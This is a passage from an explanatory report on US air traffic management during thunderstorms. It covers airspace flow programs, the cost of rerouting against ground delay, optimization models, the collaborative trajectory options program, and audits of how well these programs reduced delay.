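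The following year, New York Center gave airlines more of the planning to do. It had previously asked them to file their normal routes and let its staff make any changes, but NBAA (2014) reports that it now wanted them to file the route they thought would work best around the storms, preferably a coded departure route. Airlines knew which flights had crews close to their duty limits or could carry extra fuel, and the center's staff had no time to find out during a storm. Flights to Atlanta, Charlotte, Detroit and Chicago's two main airports still had to file normal routes, because several facilities had to coordinate any change to them.

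The old arrangement's one advantage was that flights could use a route they had filed as soon as it reopened, without another change of plan. Under the new arrangement, an airline that had guessed wrong could refile until 50 minutes before departure. After that, it had to call the center.

Early planning did not end last-minute measures. Between March and September 2017, the FAA used 549 ground stops, 443 of them for weather, and 547 ground delay programs at six large Northeast airports, according to Venuti and colleagues. Ground stops were routine even though they were the last measure on the FAA's list. Some were probably unavoidable, since a storm can close an airport with little warning.

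### When to wait

The most basic argument for waiting is that capacity lost to a false alarm cannot be recovered. Venuti and colleagues point out that airlines have to accept large cuts in traffic because of weather that hasn't yet affected any flights. Early plans also cause smaller problems. One airline told the observers that a flight that loads fuel for a long detour and then gets a shortcut may land heavier than it should.

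Some FAA managers prefer to wait as well. A traffic management supervisor concerned with New York Center's airspace told the observers that forecasts would have to be exact about place and time to be useful for planning there. The supervisor would close an airway only after storms had developed and pilots had refused to fly it, because closing it sooner would waste capacity and anger the airlines.

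But waiting removes options, because once the West Coast flights have left, managers can hold only flights from closer cities. Managers can lighten or cancel an early program if the storms don't develop, although passengers who have already waited don't get the time back. The FAA's Northeast briefing says "Waiting rarely works," so it tells the Command Center's severe weather staff to make a decision or an alternative plan before the window closes.

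The disagreement on 3 August 2017 shows why this advice is hard to follow when storms are scattered. At about 9:15 a.m., Washington Center asked for an AFP on A08, but a planner at the Command Center thought the forecast was too mild to justify one. Airlines were divided at first, but by 11:15 those on the call supported ground delay programs and opposed AFPs. Routes through Canada had become available by then, and the Command Center dropped the AFPs.

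Washington Center's supervisor was still worried, because 130 to 140 flights were due to cross A08 between 3 and 4 p.m. The Command Center replied that an AFP on top of ground delay programs and fixed routes would be "triple control." Shortly after 1 p.m., a Command Center specialist was trying to manage the extra traffic that reroutes had sent through Washington Center. This supports the supervisor's concern but doesn't prove an AFP was necessary, because it isn't clear from the notes how much capacity A08 had lost to the storms.

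The 2008 forecasts give a rough idea of when an early decision is worthwhile. SWAP followed 19 of the 55 "possible" forecasts. If managers had started a program on all 55 mornings, the benefits would have outweighed the harm only if the average benefit on a SWAP day was more than about twice the average harm from a false alarm. SWAP followed 18 of the 21 "probable" forecasts, so the benefit would have needed to be only about a sixth of the harm. The real threshold for an AFP is higher, because many SWAP days don't need one.

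If storms are likely only late in the day, the 2020 plan lets managers defer the AFP decision, provided they agree in the morning on what would trigger it and when. Waiting gives them a better forecast, and the morning agreement keeps the decision from staying open indefinitely. Deferral is less useful for early afternoon storms, because long-distance flights may have left by the time a trigger occurs.

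Airlines have also become more interested in early planning. At a March 2023 meeting, they and other operators asked the FAA to communicate "early and often" about storms and other likely causes of delay (FAA, 2023). An airline can ask for early information without accepting early restrictions, but one did both on 2 August 2017, when it used the morning's forecast to argue for moderate ground delay programs at the New York airports even though the storms were scattered.

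That evening the same airline wanted the FAA to act on the forecast again, this time by gradually raising arrival rates from 7 p.m. as the storms weakened. Flights held on the ground could take 45 minutes to three hours to reach New York, so if managers waited for the storms to clear before releasing them, the airports would have unused capacity. The FAA did not change the rates before it canceled the program at 9:44 p.m.

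## When is a longer route better than a wait on the ground?

Once the Command Center has issued an AFP, an airline knows how long each of its flights is due to wait and can compare that with a route-out. A minute in the air costs more than a minute at the gate, so the detour has to avoid more minutes than it adds. If the wait is *g* minutes at a cost of *c<sub>g</sub>* each, and the detour adds *e* minutes of flying at *c<sub>a</sub>* each, the detour is cheaper when

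$$c_a\,e < c_g\,g$$

The answer therefore depends on how much a minute of flying costs relative to a minute of waiting on the ground. If flying costs twice as much, a 20-minute detour is cheaper only if the wait would be longer than 40 minutes.

### What a minute costs

Running an aircraft cost an average of $100.76 a minute in 2024, counting both flying and taxiing, according to *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025) by Airlines for America, the trade association of the large US airlines. Crew accounted for $35.23 of that, fuel for $33.06, maintenance for $18.30, aircraft ownership for $10.19 and everything else for $3.98.

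IATA, the international airline association, gives no figure for the cost of a minute at the gate, but its cost breakdown allows a rough estimate. According to its *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026), a delay at the gate uses almost no fuel. Taking out fuel leaves about $68 a minute. Part of the maintenance cost also depends on how long the aircraft runs, and taking out all maintenance as well leaves about $49. By this estimate, a minute in the air costs 1.5 to 2 times as much as a minute at the gate. Kulkarni (2018), in *Model of Collaborative Trajectory Options Program Performance*, a NASA study, says people in the field commonly assume a ratio of two to three.

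A 25-minute detour would cost about $2,500 at the 2024 average cost per minute, as much as a wait of 37 to 51 minutes. The detour would probably cost more than that, because the average includes taxiing, which uses less fuel than flying. 560 The Answer's *US carriers spent $6.5B on fuel in April* (2026) reports that IATA expects jet fuel to cost nearly 70 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. If the 2024 fuel cost rose by that much, a minute of flying would cost about $124, and the same detour would cost as much as a wait of 46 to 63 minutes.

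Counting passengers' time makes a longer route worthwhile after a shorter wait. The National Academies' *Estimating the Cost of Staffing-Related Flight Delays* (2025) assumes 106 passengers on an average flight and values their time at $62.04 an hour each, or about $110 a minute for the whole aircraft. Passengers lose the same time whether they are delayed at the gate or in the air, so this amount is added to the cost of a minute in either place. At 2024 fuel costs, this reduces the ratio of airborne to ground cost to between 1.2 and 1.3, and the 25-minute detour becomes worthwhile once the wait exceeds about half an hour. The airline doesn't pay for most of the passengers' lost time, so it may keep a flight at the gate when its passengers would be better off taking the longer route.

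### Fuel, crews and connections

A fixed cost per minute works best for short waits. IATA notes that longer delays usually cost more per minute, because passengers miss connections and the aircraft is late for its next flight. A wait that takes the crew past its duty-hour limit may also force the airline to find a relief crew.

These costs can jump once a delay reaches a certain length. If most of a flight's passengers will miss their connections after a 40-minute delay, a detour that makes them 25 minutes late may be worth much more than the time it saves. If they will miss them after 20 minutes, neither choice saves the connections, and the airline might as well take the cheaper one. An aircraft that can't carry enough fuel for the detour has to wait, whatever the wait costs.

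The airline also has to guess how long the wait will actually be. *Decision Support Capabilities for Effective Application of Collaborative Trajectory Options Programs (CTOP)* (Ball, 2018) describes research at the University of California, Berkeley, on how airlines behaved in past AFPs. Flights that stayed in a program had an average initial delay of 65 minutes, while flights that routed out had 17, the opposite of what the simple comparison predicts.

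Ball suggests that airlines were gambling on shorter delays as other flights left the queue. The average delay for the flights that stayed did fall, to 33 minutes. With a cost ratio of two, a 25-minute detour is cheaper than a 65-minute wait but more expensive than a 33-minute one, so waiting could make sense. Alternatively, the flights that left may have had short detours available while the others did not. Ball calls the data an imperfect sample, and the averages alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

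### What the other flights gain

When a flight reroutes around a storm area, the flights behind it in the queue can move up. In the earlier example, eight flights are due at an AFP line two minutes apart but can cross only every five minutes, and their delays add up to 84 minutes. If the fourth flight routes out of the AFP, it avoids its own 9-minute delay. The fifth to eighth flights each move up one slot and save 5 minutes, for a total of 20. This cuts the queue's total delay by 29 minutes, only 9 of which are saved by the flight that reroutes.

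Suppose the detour takes 15 minutes and, for the moment, that a minute costs the same in the air as on the ground. If the fourth flight took the detour, the total delay across the eight flights would fall by 14 minutes, but its own delay would rise by 6 minutes. An operator considering only that flight would therefore keep it in the queue.

The conclusion depends on how much a minute of flying costs relative to a minute on the ground. If it costs twice as much, the 15-minute detour is equivalent to 30 ground minutes, slightly more than the 29 it saves, so it benefits neither the group nor the flight itself. Their interests still differ at that ratio, because a detour is worthwhile for the group if it takes less than 14.5 minutes, but for the flight only if it takes less than 4.5.

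The gap is widest near the front of the queue.

| Flight that leaves | Delay it avoids | Delay the others avoid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| 3 | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| 4 | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| 5 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 7 | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| 8 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

All figures are minutes. The second flight would help the others most by leaving, but it has the least reason to leave. The first flight isn't delayed, and no other flight can use its slot because the second isn't due until 18:02. The eighth flight has the most reason to leave, though this wouldn't help any other flight. Airlines may choose to move too few flights, and CANSO advises that mandatory measures will normally be needed when airlines don't take up optional routes.

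Slot ownership can close the gap for an airline with several flights in the queue. Suppose one airline operates the fourth and eighth flights. It first swaps their slots, so that the eighth crosses at 18:15 with a delay of one minute instead of 21. It then sends the fourth flight around the storm and gives up the 18:35 slot. The airline has avoided the whole 29 minutes of delay, 9 on the fourth flight and 20 on the eighth. A detour is now worthwhile for the airline, as well as for the group, if it is no worse than 29 minutes of ground delay.

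If the airline's other flight is the sixth, the airline keeps 19 of the 29 minutes, and the seventh and eighth flights share the rest. An operator with only one flight in the queue still gets 9. Owning slots therefore helps a business jet or a small airline little, and it helps a large airline only if its later flights can use the slots its earlier flights vacate.

### The general problem

Real storms affect many sectors, and each flight may have several possible routes and take-off times. A planner who knew all the costs could look for the cheapest combination that overloads no sector. Let *x<sub>frt</sub>* be 1 if flight *f* takes route *r* and leaves at time *t*, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *c<sub>frt</sub>* be the cost of that choice in delay and extra flying. The problem is to choose the *x* values that minimize

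$$\sum_f\sum_r\sum_t c_{frt}\,x_{frt}$$

subject to

$$\sum_r\sum_t x_{frt}=1 \quad\text{for every flight } f$$

$$\sum_f\sum_r\sum_t a_{frt}^{sp}\,x_{frt}\le C_{sp} \quad\text{for every sector } s \text{ and period } p$$

The first condition gives each flight exactly one route and one take-off time. In the second, *a* is 1 if the choice would put the flight in sector *s* during period *p*, and *C<sub>sp</sub>* is the number of flights the sector can take in that period.

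Suppose that, for each of the eight flights, a detour is equivalent to 15 minutes of ground delay. The plan with the lowest total delay sends the second, fourth and fifth flights around the storm, which counts as 45 minutes. The other five then cross with delays of 0, 1, 0, 3 and 6 minutes, for a total of 55 minutes, compared with 84 if everyone waits. But the three rerouted flights would have waited only 3, 9 and 12 minutes, so each is worse off than it would have been in the queue.

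With thousands of flights, nobody can check every combination. Dimitris Bertsimas and Sarah Stock Patterson made large cases practical in *The Air Traffic Flow Management Problem with Enroute Capacities* (1998). Their basic model keeps each flight on a fixed route and decides when it leaves and how long it spends in each sector, within the limits of its speed. Its variables don't record when a flight enters a sector. Instead, *w* is 1 if flight *f* has reached sector *j* by time *t*, and it stays at 1 from then on. A flight is in a sector if it has reached that sector but not the next one, *j′*, so the capacity condition is

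$$\sum_f\left(w_{ft}^{\,j}-w_{ft}^{\,j'}\right)\le S_j(t)$$

where *S<sub>j</sub>(t)* is the capacity of sector *j* at time *t*. If a flight reaches one sector at 18:10 and the next at 18:20, the difference is 1 at 18:15 and 0 at 18:25.

Writing the problem this way makes it much easier to solve. A computer usually starts by allowing fractions, such as half a flight leaving at 18:00 and half at 18:15, and then has to search for a good answer in whole flights. With the "by" variables, the first answer is often already in whole flights, or close to it. Bertsimas and Stock Patterson used this method to solve realistic problems with several thousand flights.

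They also outlined ways to add rerouting, but listing every complete route for every flight makes the problem very large. Bertsimas, Guglielmo Lulli and Amedeo Odoni found a more compact method in *An Integer Optimization Approach to Large-Scale Air Traffic Flow Management* (2011). Their model gives each flight a network of sectors and applies local rules, for example that a flight can enter a sector only from one that precedes it in the network. The computer can then build a route sector by sector while also choosing ground delays, speeds and airborne holding. The model solved problems about the size of the whole US system quickly enough for daily planning.

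The model's cost of delay rises slightly faster than the delay itself, so two delays of 15 minutes cost less than one of 30. This makes the model less likely to load all the delay on a few flights. But a plan can spread delay fairly among flights and still cost one airline more than another, so this doesn't settle which airlines should fly the detours.

### When capacity is uncertain

Both models take the capacity of each sector as known. A planner with only a forecast also has to consider that the storm may not develop. A flight waiting at the gate could then leave, but one that had taken the longer route would already have burned the extra fuel.

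In the example with eight flights, suppose the planner has to commit the second, fourth and fifth to their detours before knowing whether the storm will form. This plan causes 55 minutes of total delay if the storm forms and 45 if it doesn't, because the three flights still fly their detours. Keeping all eight flights in the queue causes 84 minutes of delay if the storm forms and none if it doesn't, provided managers cancel the program before any flight has waited. The detours have the lower expected delay only if the chance of a storm is above about 61 percent.

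Models of uncertain capacity do this calculation on a larger scale. They assign a probability to each way the storm might develop, then separate the decisions planners must make now from those that can wait for a better forecast. The result depends on the probabilities as well as the costs, and weather forecasts don't always provide reliable probabilities.

A central planner would also need to know what every delay and detour costs every operator. Airlines know much more about these costs than the FAA does, and they may not want to share what they know. In *Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)*, Estes and Ball (2019) note that most earlier research took the point of view of either the air traffic provider or the airline. In its own attempt to combine routes and delays, the FAA divides the work between itself and the airlines.

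### The collaborative trajectory options program

A group of FAA and airline specialists began developing the idea for the collaborative trajectory options program (CTOP) in 2006, and the FAA added it to its national traffic management system in 2014. An AFP assigns a flight a delay and leaves the operator to find a route around the affected airspace. In a CTOP, the operator submits a list of acceptable routes in advance, and the software assigns one of them, with or without a delay.

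The Command Center starts by drawing one or more flow constrained areas and setting a capacity for each. FAA's *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2014), a circular for operators, gives the example of a line of thunderstorms running north to south. One area covers the storms, and two others limit the traffic passing north and south of them, so the software can count detouring flights against the capacity of the airspace they enter.

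The operator's list is called a trajectory options set. Each option has a route, an altitude, a speed and a relative trajectory cost, which is how much worse the option is than the operator's favorite, measured in minutes of ground delay. In an example from Estes and Ball, a detour takes 10 minutes longer than the direct route, and the airline thinks a minute in the air is as bad as two on the ground. The direct route then has a relative cost of 0 and the detour 20. An option can also have a start time, an end time and a minimum notice period, which the airline may need for loading fuel.

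The software takes flights one at a time, in the order they are due to reach the first constrained area. For each option, it finds the earliest usable slot and works out the ground delay needed to meet it. An option that avoids all constrained areas needs no slot. The software adds the ground delay to the relative cost and gives the flight the option with the lowest sum. The operator must then file that route, under FAA rules for traffic managers.

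### From Denver to Washington

The FAA circular lists seven options for a Boeing 757 from Denver to Washington Dulles that can take off no earlier than 19:57 UTC. It gives the relative costs but no ground delays, so most of the delays in this table are invented to show the calculation. Only the delays of 33 and 48 minutes follow from the circular, because the operator set start times of 20:30 and 20:45 for those options.

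| Route by way of | Relative cost | Ground delay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City and St. Louis | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Kansas City and Indianapolis | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Iowa City, at 31,000 feet | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Iowa City, at 35,000 feet | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Northern Iowa and Milwaukee | 65 | 33 | 98 |
| Pueblo and Wichita | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Oklahoma City and Nashville | 120 | 48 | 168 |

The flight gets the higher of the two routes over Iowa City, with a sum of 60, and takes off at 20:07. The direct route would have required a 70-minute wait. The route over Pueblo and Wichita needs no wait, but the operator considers it as bad as a 90-minute wait at the gate.

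A small change in the delays can change the route. If the wait for the higher Iowa City route grew from 10 minutes to 20, that route's sum would be 70, and the flight would go over Indianapolis. If the wait for the direct route fell below 60 minutes, the flight would go direct. The Command Center can revise a CTOP as the weather changes, and the software may then move flights from long routes back to shorter ones.

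If an operator sends no list, the software treats its filed route as the only option and assigns whatever delay that route requires. If a flight's destination has a ground delay program, the flight keeps its take-off time from that program and gets the route with the lowest relative cost. After the software has assigned routes and times, airlines can swap them among their own flights.

### What the lowest sum leaves out

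The CTOP rule assigns each flight in turn its best option, without accounting for the effect on the flights behind it. If each of the eight flights has a detour with a relative cost of 15 minutes, the first five wait as before. The sixth would wait 15 minutes, the same as the cost of its detour, so it stays in the queue. The seventh and eighth would wait longer, so they divert. The total cost is 75 minutes, which is 9 less than if every flight waits but 20 more than in the best plan, which diverts the second, fourth and fifth flights.

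Estes and Ball describe the same effect with a formula. If *R* flights a minute are due at the line and it can take only a fraction *a* of them, a flight with *k* others ahead of it waits

$$d(k)=\frac{(1-a)\,k}{aR}$$

minutes. In the example, *R* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.4, so each flight waits three minutes longer than the one before. If every flight has a detour with a relative cost of *g*, the queue stops growing when the wait reaches *g*. After that, every flight pays *g*, either by waiting or by taking the detour.

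In Ball's example, one flight a minute is due to cross the line, which can take only one every two minutes, and the detour has a relative cost of 10 minutes. Under the CTOP rule, delays and detours for the first 25 flights add up to 195 minutes. If every second flight took the detour from the beginning, no queue would form. The twelve detours would count for 10 minutes each and the other thirteen flights would have no delay, for a total of 120 minutes.

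Early detours suit a long storm with a reliable forecast. Estes and Ball acknowledge that the existing rule works well when capacity changes, while early detours depend on capacity staying low for a long time. Operators would also have to agree on whose flights take the detours.

### Why an airline might hide a route

An airline can sometimes do better by leaving a good option off its list. Suppose the airline with the fourth and eighth flights has a detour for the fourth with a relative cost of only 5, and no other flight has an alternative. If the airline lists the detour, the software compares 5 with a wait of 9 and sends the flight around the storm. The fifth flight takes the vacated slot, and the eighth flight's delay falls by only 5 minutes, to 16. The airline's total cost is 5 plus 16, or 21.

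If the airline doesn't list the detour, the fourth flight gets the 18:15 slot. The airline then gives that slot to the eighth flight, as it could in an AFP, and reroutes the fourth itself. Its total cost is 6. The 15 minutes it saves come from the fifth, sixth and seventh flights, which no longer move up.

This conflicts with the principle behind the older delay programs. NEXTOR (2019), a university research center for aviation, summarizes that principle as encouraging airlines to provide up-to-date information, or at least not penalizing them for it. Estes and Ball propose treating a CTOP detour like a canceled flight, so that compression gives the airline first use of the empty slot.

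They also propose a second change, which is for the software to add up the airline's costs with and without the detour before choosing a route for a flight, including what the airline's other flights would gain by moving up. They tested both changes on the traffic across the A05 line during four hours of an AFP on 6 September 2016. They had no data on the real costs of the detours, so they generated these costs at random and repeated the test 100 times. Costs in the table are average minutes of ground delay, or their equivalent, per flight.

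| Method | Airlines list every option: before swaps | After swaps and reroutes | Airlines may hide options: before swaps | After swaps and reroutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTOP as designed | 27.4 | 23.4 | 44.1 | 22.5 |
| CTOP with compression | 25.8 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 22.8 |
| Compression, counting gains to the airline's other flights | 21.0 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 19.8 |

When airlines hid some of their options, the first allocation was much worse, but after they adjusted it, the final cost was slightly lower than when they listed everything. Hiding options may harm traffic managers more than airlines. If costs fall by half after the software assigns the routes, many flights have moved, and managers can't rely on the first allocation to predict where traffic will go.

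The test also included a method without trajectory options, in which flights got slots in scheduled order and the airlines then did all the swapping and rerouting themselves. The final cost was 25.1 minutes per flight, only 1.7 more than with CTOP as designed. Real airlines wouldn't respond as perfectly as the simulated ones, so CTOP could help more in practice. But an airline that already manages its slots well in an AFP may not gain much from learning to use CTOP.

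### Few uses since 2014

CTOP has seen little use. Kulkarni reported in July 2018 that the FAA had used it only in a few tests and that most airlines were unwilling to take part, partly because they had little information about its benefits. Estes and Ball wrote in 2019 that it had "not lived up to its potential." The FAA does not appear to have published a count of CTOPs, so the program's use since then is harder to judge.

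The Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP) remains available. FAA's *Trajectory-Based Operations (TBO)*, part of the current manual for traffic managers, lists it alongside ground delay programs and AFPs, and FAA's *Introduction to Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* directs users to training courses. CANSO's 2026 tables of flow measures include AFPs and playbook routes but not CTOP. The tables are for air traffic providers worldwide, so the omission is only weak evidence about the United States.

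Part of the problem is that managers have to design several constrained areas and set a rate for each, and airlines need new software to send their lists. Ball describes CTOP as a tool that could do many things but is hard to understand and use.

Airlines also find it hard to choose relative costs. Kulkarni notes that the error can be as high as 50 percent, given the usual assumption that a minute in the air costs as much as two to three on the ground. The software adds one fixed number to the delay, while the real cost may jump when passengers start to miss connections. Errors matter most when the sums for two routes are close. Otherwise, a flight with a wrong number may still get the same route.

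The benefit to each airline also depends on how many others take part. Kulkarni simulated four hours in which demand for a block of airspace was 19 flights an hour and capacity was 12. Delays fell sharply as the number of flights with several options rose from zero to six an hour, then changed little, because six detours an hour removed most of the excess. When few flights had several options, they were more than an hour better off than the rest. This advantage shrank as their number grew, because flights with only one option also benefit when others leave the queue.

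An airline that joined early could therefore have gained a lot on days when the FAA ran a CTOP. But the same study found that required reroutes reduce delay more than a CTOP does when too few flights have options. That gives managers a reason not to run a CTOP until more airlines take part, and airlines have little reason to pay for the software while managers seldom run the program.

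## Do these programs reduce delay, and who takes the diverted load?

Unlike CTOP, AFPs came into regular use in their first summer. AIN's *Expanded FAA program targets weather delays* (2007) quotes FAA Administrator Marion Blakey as saying the agency ran 36 of them on 19 days from June through August 2006 and cut delays by 21 percent. The article also gives a smaller FAA figure for bad-weather days at major Northeast airports, a 9 percent drop in delays from the year before, which saved airlines and the public about $100 million a year. CBS News reported the same 9 percent drop but described the $100 million as a forecast.

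### What the FAA compared

The two percentages come from different comparisons. According to AviationPros' *FAA Acts to Head off Cruel Summer for Fliers* (2007), the 21 percent came from FAA models and applies to weather delays on the 19 days with AFPs. The 9 percent comes from comparing bad-weather days in 2006 with those in 2005.

Analysts can use a model to compare two plans under identical weather and traffic, but the result depends on what managers are assumed to have done without an AFP. Managers had used the older method of delaying whole airports only a couple of times in 2004, so on many of the 19 days they might have relied on reroutes, spacing and ground stops instead. Neither news report identifies the alternative used in the models, so the 21 percent may not be the saving over what managers would have done.

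The comparison with 2005 uses real delays, but the storms were different. Leaving out good-weather days doesn't solve this, because one bad-weather day can be much worse than another.

The choice of 2005 as the baseline also matters. Wright, in *Aviation System Performance During the Summer Convective Weather Season*, found that the number of flights delayed more than an hour rose nearly 50 percent from the summer of 2003 to the summer of 2005, even after adjusting for the location and intensity of storms. If 2005 was an unusually bad year, delays might have fallen in 2006 without any new program. But Wright linked the increase to a growing concentration of flights at busy hubs. If that trend continued, delays would have risen again without AFPs, and the true benefit of AFPs was more than 9 percent.

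In *The Outlook for Summer Air Travel*, Krakowski and Reynolds (2008) of the FAA told a Senate subcommittee that 58 AFPs between May and August 2007 had saved airlines about $68 million, or roughly $1.2 million per program. They didn't explain what they had compared or how they had allowed for weather and traffic. The $68 million is also hard to compare with the $100 million for 2006, because the 2006 figure includes savings to the public.

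The largest estimate comes from the team that designed the AFP. *Reducing Flight Delays Through Better Traffic Management* puts the benefits to operators and passengers at almost $190 million over 2006 and 2007, compared with less than $5 million for design and development. Even a tenth of that benefit would be almost four times the development cost. The paper's forecast of $2.8 billion over ten years is less certain. Its yearly average is about three times that of 2006 and 2007, and it assumes the FAA will use AFPs more widely and for new purposes.

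The designers may have adjusted their estimate for the weather, since *Reducing Flight Delays Through Better Traffic Management* cites a 2007 weather index for judging the performance of the airspace system. Such indexes give a storm more weight if more scheduled flights would pass through it. This makes seasons easier to compare, but it doesn't separate the effect of AFPs from the effects of other changes.

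No published evaluation appears to compare AFPs with the older method on days matched for both weather and traffic. Such days would be hard to find. Underhill, DeLaura and Robinson's *Severe Weather Avoidance Program Performance Metrics for New York Departure Operations* describes each storm day as a unique mix of demand, weather, initiatives and traffic movements. The evidence that AFPs saved money is reasonable, since they spare flights that would never have met the storm, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

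### What the auditors found

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Observations on Short-Term Capacity Initiatives* (2008) states that the 2006 AFPs kept the FAA from relying solely on widespread ground delay programs, which would have needlessly delayed thousands of flights. It gives no calculation to support this.

Five months earlier, the inspector general had given Congress less encouraging numbers in *Status Report on Actions Underway To Address Flight Delays* (Scovel, 2008), which compared June through August 2006 with the same months in 2007 at 55 airports.

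| | Summer 2006 | Summer 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled flights | 1,986,654 | 2,014,279 | +1% |
| Delayed flights | 539,000 | 621,000 | +15% |
| Average length of arrival delay (minutes) | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Canceled flights | 37,396 | 47,911 | +28% |

Between those two summers, the FAA expanded AFPs from 7 locations to 18. Delays rose sharply over the same period, even though total traffic hardly changed.

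Much of the problem was at the airports, so the increase in delay doesn't show that AFPs failed. Scovel's office examined 15 airports with large increases in delay. At six of them, airlines had scheduled flights at or above the airport's capacity in the best weather. Scheduled flights at Kennedy had also risen by at least 20 percent. An AFP could hold traffic back from a storm over Ohio, but it could not add runway capacity at Kennedy. Scovel still urged the FAA to add more AFP locations.

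The rise in cancellations is also hard to reconcile with the Command Center's suspicion that airlines were more reluctant to cancel flights that summer. The managers may still have been right about storm days in the Northeast, which the national total doesn't show separately.

In *National Airspace System* (Fleming, 2008), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the measures planned for the following summer. It reported that the FAA had not estimated how much 17 short-term measures for New York, including a new kind of airspace flow program, would reduce delay. Airlines, airports and industry experts expected the measures to help only slightly.

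Fleming also found that the government's data on the causes of delay were too broad to identify where a delay began. If an AFP holds a flight from Chicago to Newark for an hour and the same aircraft then leaves late for Miami, the data list the Miami delay under "late arriving aircraft", a category that accounted for 38 percent of delays in 2007. The data therefore can't be used to measure how much delay an AFP causes or prevents on later flights.

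At the same hearing, Krakowski and Reynolds gave a comparison that took some account of the weather. May 2008 had far more severe weather than May 2007, yet according to preliminary figures for 35 airports, average delay fell by almost 1 percent and the number of flights delayed more than an hour fell by 8 percent. They credited several measures, including AFPs that managers could now adjust as storms changed. But there were also about 2 percent fewer flights, and a small cut in traffic can reduce delays considerably when an airport is full.

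A year later, Scovel testified that reduced capacity, scheduling practices, new fees and fewer passengers explained the improvement in 2008 and 2009 better than government action did, according to Business Travel News' *DOT IG Flight Cutbacks Not Government Boosting Air On Time Performance*. He found no evidence that the department's 2007 initiatives for crowded airports had helped. Those initiatives were separate from the original AFPs, so his finding doesn't settle whether AFPs worked.

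The inspector general reviewed FAA delay data again in 2026 and found that the agency uses the data to identify inefficiencies and is improving their reliability with a new system called Wilbur, according to NATA's *DOT OIG Reviews FAA Flight Delay Data* (2026). Better data could help evaluate AFPs, but storm days still won't be comparable with one another.

### When one program leads to another

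Evaluations also have to include effects outside the storm area. The FAA's *FAQ* on weather delays warns that when storms block a busy route, traffic moves into neighboring airspace, which can become overcrowded if managers don't control the flow.

The FAA's 2020 plan for the Northeast separates primary programs, which manage the effects of a storm, from secondary programs, which manage the extra traffic from reroutes. When storms block much of Cleveland Center, for example, the airspace flow program (AFP) there is primary, and the AFP limiting diverted traffic through Washington Center is secondary.

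A secondary program can delay many flights whose planned routes were clear of the storm. Suppose 140 flights an hour normally cross a line into Washington Center, which can take 150. For three hours, another 30 flights an hour arrive from the blocked routes. Demand is now 170 an hour, so a secondary program lets through 150 and the queue grows by 20 an hour. The wait reaches 24 minutes by the end of the three hours and averages 12.

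If the program treats all the flights alike, the total delay is 6,120 minutes. Only 90 of the 510 flights came from the blocked routes. The other 420 were already planned to go through Washington Center, and they take more than four-fifths of the delay.

Diverting the 90 flights could still be worthwhile if it removed more than 68 minutes of delay from the queue for Cleveland Center for each diverted flight, not counting the cost of the extra distance. That is possible for flights near the front of a long queue. But an airline deciding whether to divert sees an average wait of only 12 minutes at the Washington line. It has no reason to count the delay it causes to other airlines' flights there, so it may divert a flight even when waiting would be better for the system as a whole.

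Managers can avoid this queue by not running a secondary program, but then controllers have to handle the extra flights. In Welch and colleagues' sector model, going from 12 aircraft to 16 increases conflict work by about three-quarters. This assumes the new flights mix with the old ones in the usual way. If they cross the normal streams at unfamiliar points, the increase could be greater.

The unexpectedly heavy traffic through Washington Center on 27 June 2007 suggests that the diverted load can be large. But no published study appears to compare controllers' workload, sector overloads or safety reports on reroute days with those on similar days without reroutes.

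Counting overloads would not be enough for such a study, because reroutes are not the only cause. In New York, for example, controllers had been leaving larger gaps than necessary between aircraft on final approach. Scovel reported that this made airport arrival rates unreliable and increased the risk of unplanned holding and overloaded sectors. The FAA had not measured how much the extra spacing contributed to the delays of 2007.

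### Arrivals before departures

When too many flights get through an AFP, New York's departures may have to wait so that arrivals can use the departure airspace. Robinson and colleagues report that this happened in about half of the storm events researchers observed in 2007 while testing a planning tool for New York departures.

Putting arrivals first makes sense because an aircraft in the air can't wait indefinitely. But the AFP's delay figures don't include delays to the departures that make room for them. A flight from Chicago may reach LaGuardia only 20 minutes late while a flight to Atlanta waits there two hours to take off. Only the Chicago flight is in the AFP, so an evaluation of the delays the program assigned would miss the two-hour delay.

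In the summer of 2007, departures from Kennedy waited an average of more than an hour between leaving the gate and taking off for much of the evening, according to Scovel. The number of flights at the airport that held passengers on the ground for an hour or more rose from 3,483 to 6,441. These figures cover days with and without storms, and Kennedy also had many more scheduled flights, so they can't show how much of the waiting was due to arrivals taking the departures' airspace.

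The new kind of AFP that Fleming described was meant to let flights leave the New York airports freely and move the delay to other airports in the region. For example, if the shared airspace could take only 60 flights an hour and New York used 50 of those places instead of 40, nearby airports would have 10 left instead of 20. The FAA was still working on this program in July 2008. It might have cleared taxiways at the busiest airports, but passengers at smaller airports would have waited longer.

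### What counts as a fair share

AFPs assign slots in scheduled order, regardless of airline. When the program began, Jo Damato of NBAA told AIN that "everyone gets an equitable share of the delay."

A rule that treats flights equally can still delay one airline more than another. In the earlier example of eight flights, an airline operating the first four would have a total delay of 18 minutes, while one operating the last four would have 66 minutes. These differences may even out over many storm days, but not if an airline's flights reach its hub at the same busy time every afternoon.

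The scheduled order also does not reflect how many passengers are on board or how many will miss connections. Defenders can reply that an airline can protect its most important flights by swapping slots. A published schedule is also easy to check, whereas every airline would have a reason to exaggerate its costs if the FAA gave priority to the flights with the costliest delays.

Some researchers have looked for other ways to divide the delay in ground delay programs, which use the same principle. In the University of Maryland dissertation *Optimization Models for Speed Control in Air Traffic Management*, Jones proposes rationing airport access more equitably among airlines and slowing some flights in the air. Jones says the full benefits would depend on future air traffic technology, but expects substantial improvements from a simpler version.

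Yan, Vaze and Barnhart (2018), in *Airline-driven ground delay programs*, note that most models from three decades of research are centralized, and assess the benefits of letting airlines drive the design instead. This would use airlines' knowledge of their own costs. But airlines with different schedules will want different programs, so the FAA would still need a fair way to choose between them.

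### Long flights and short ones

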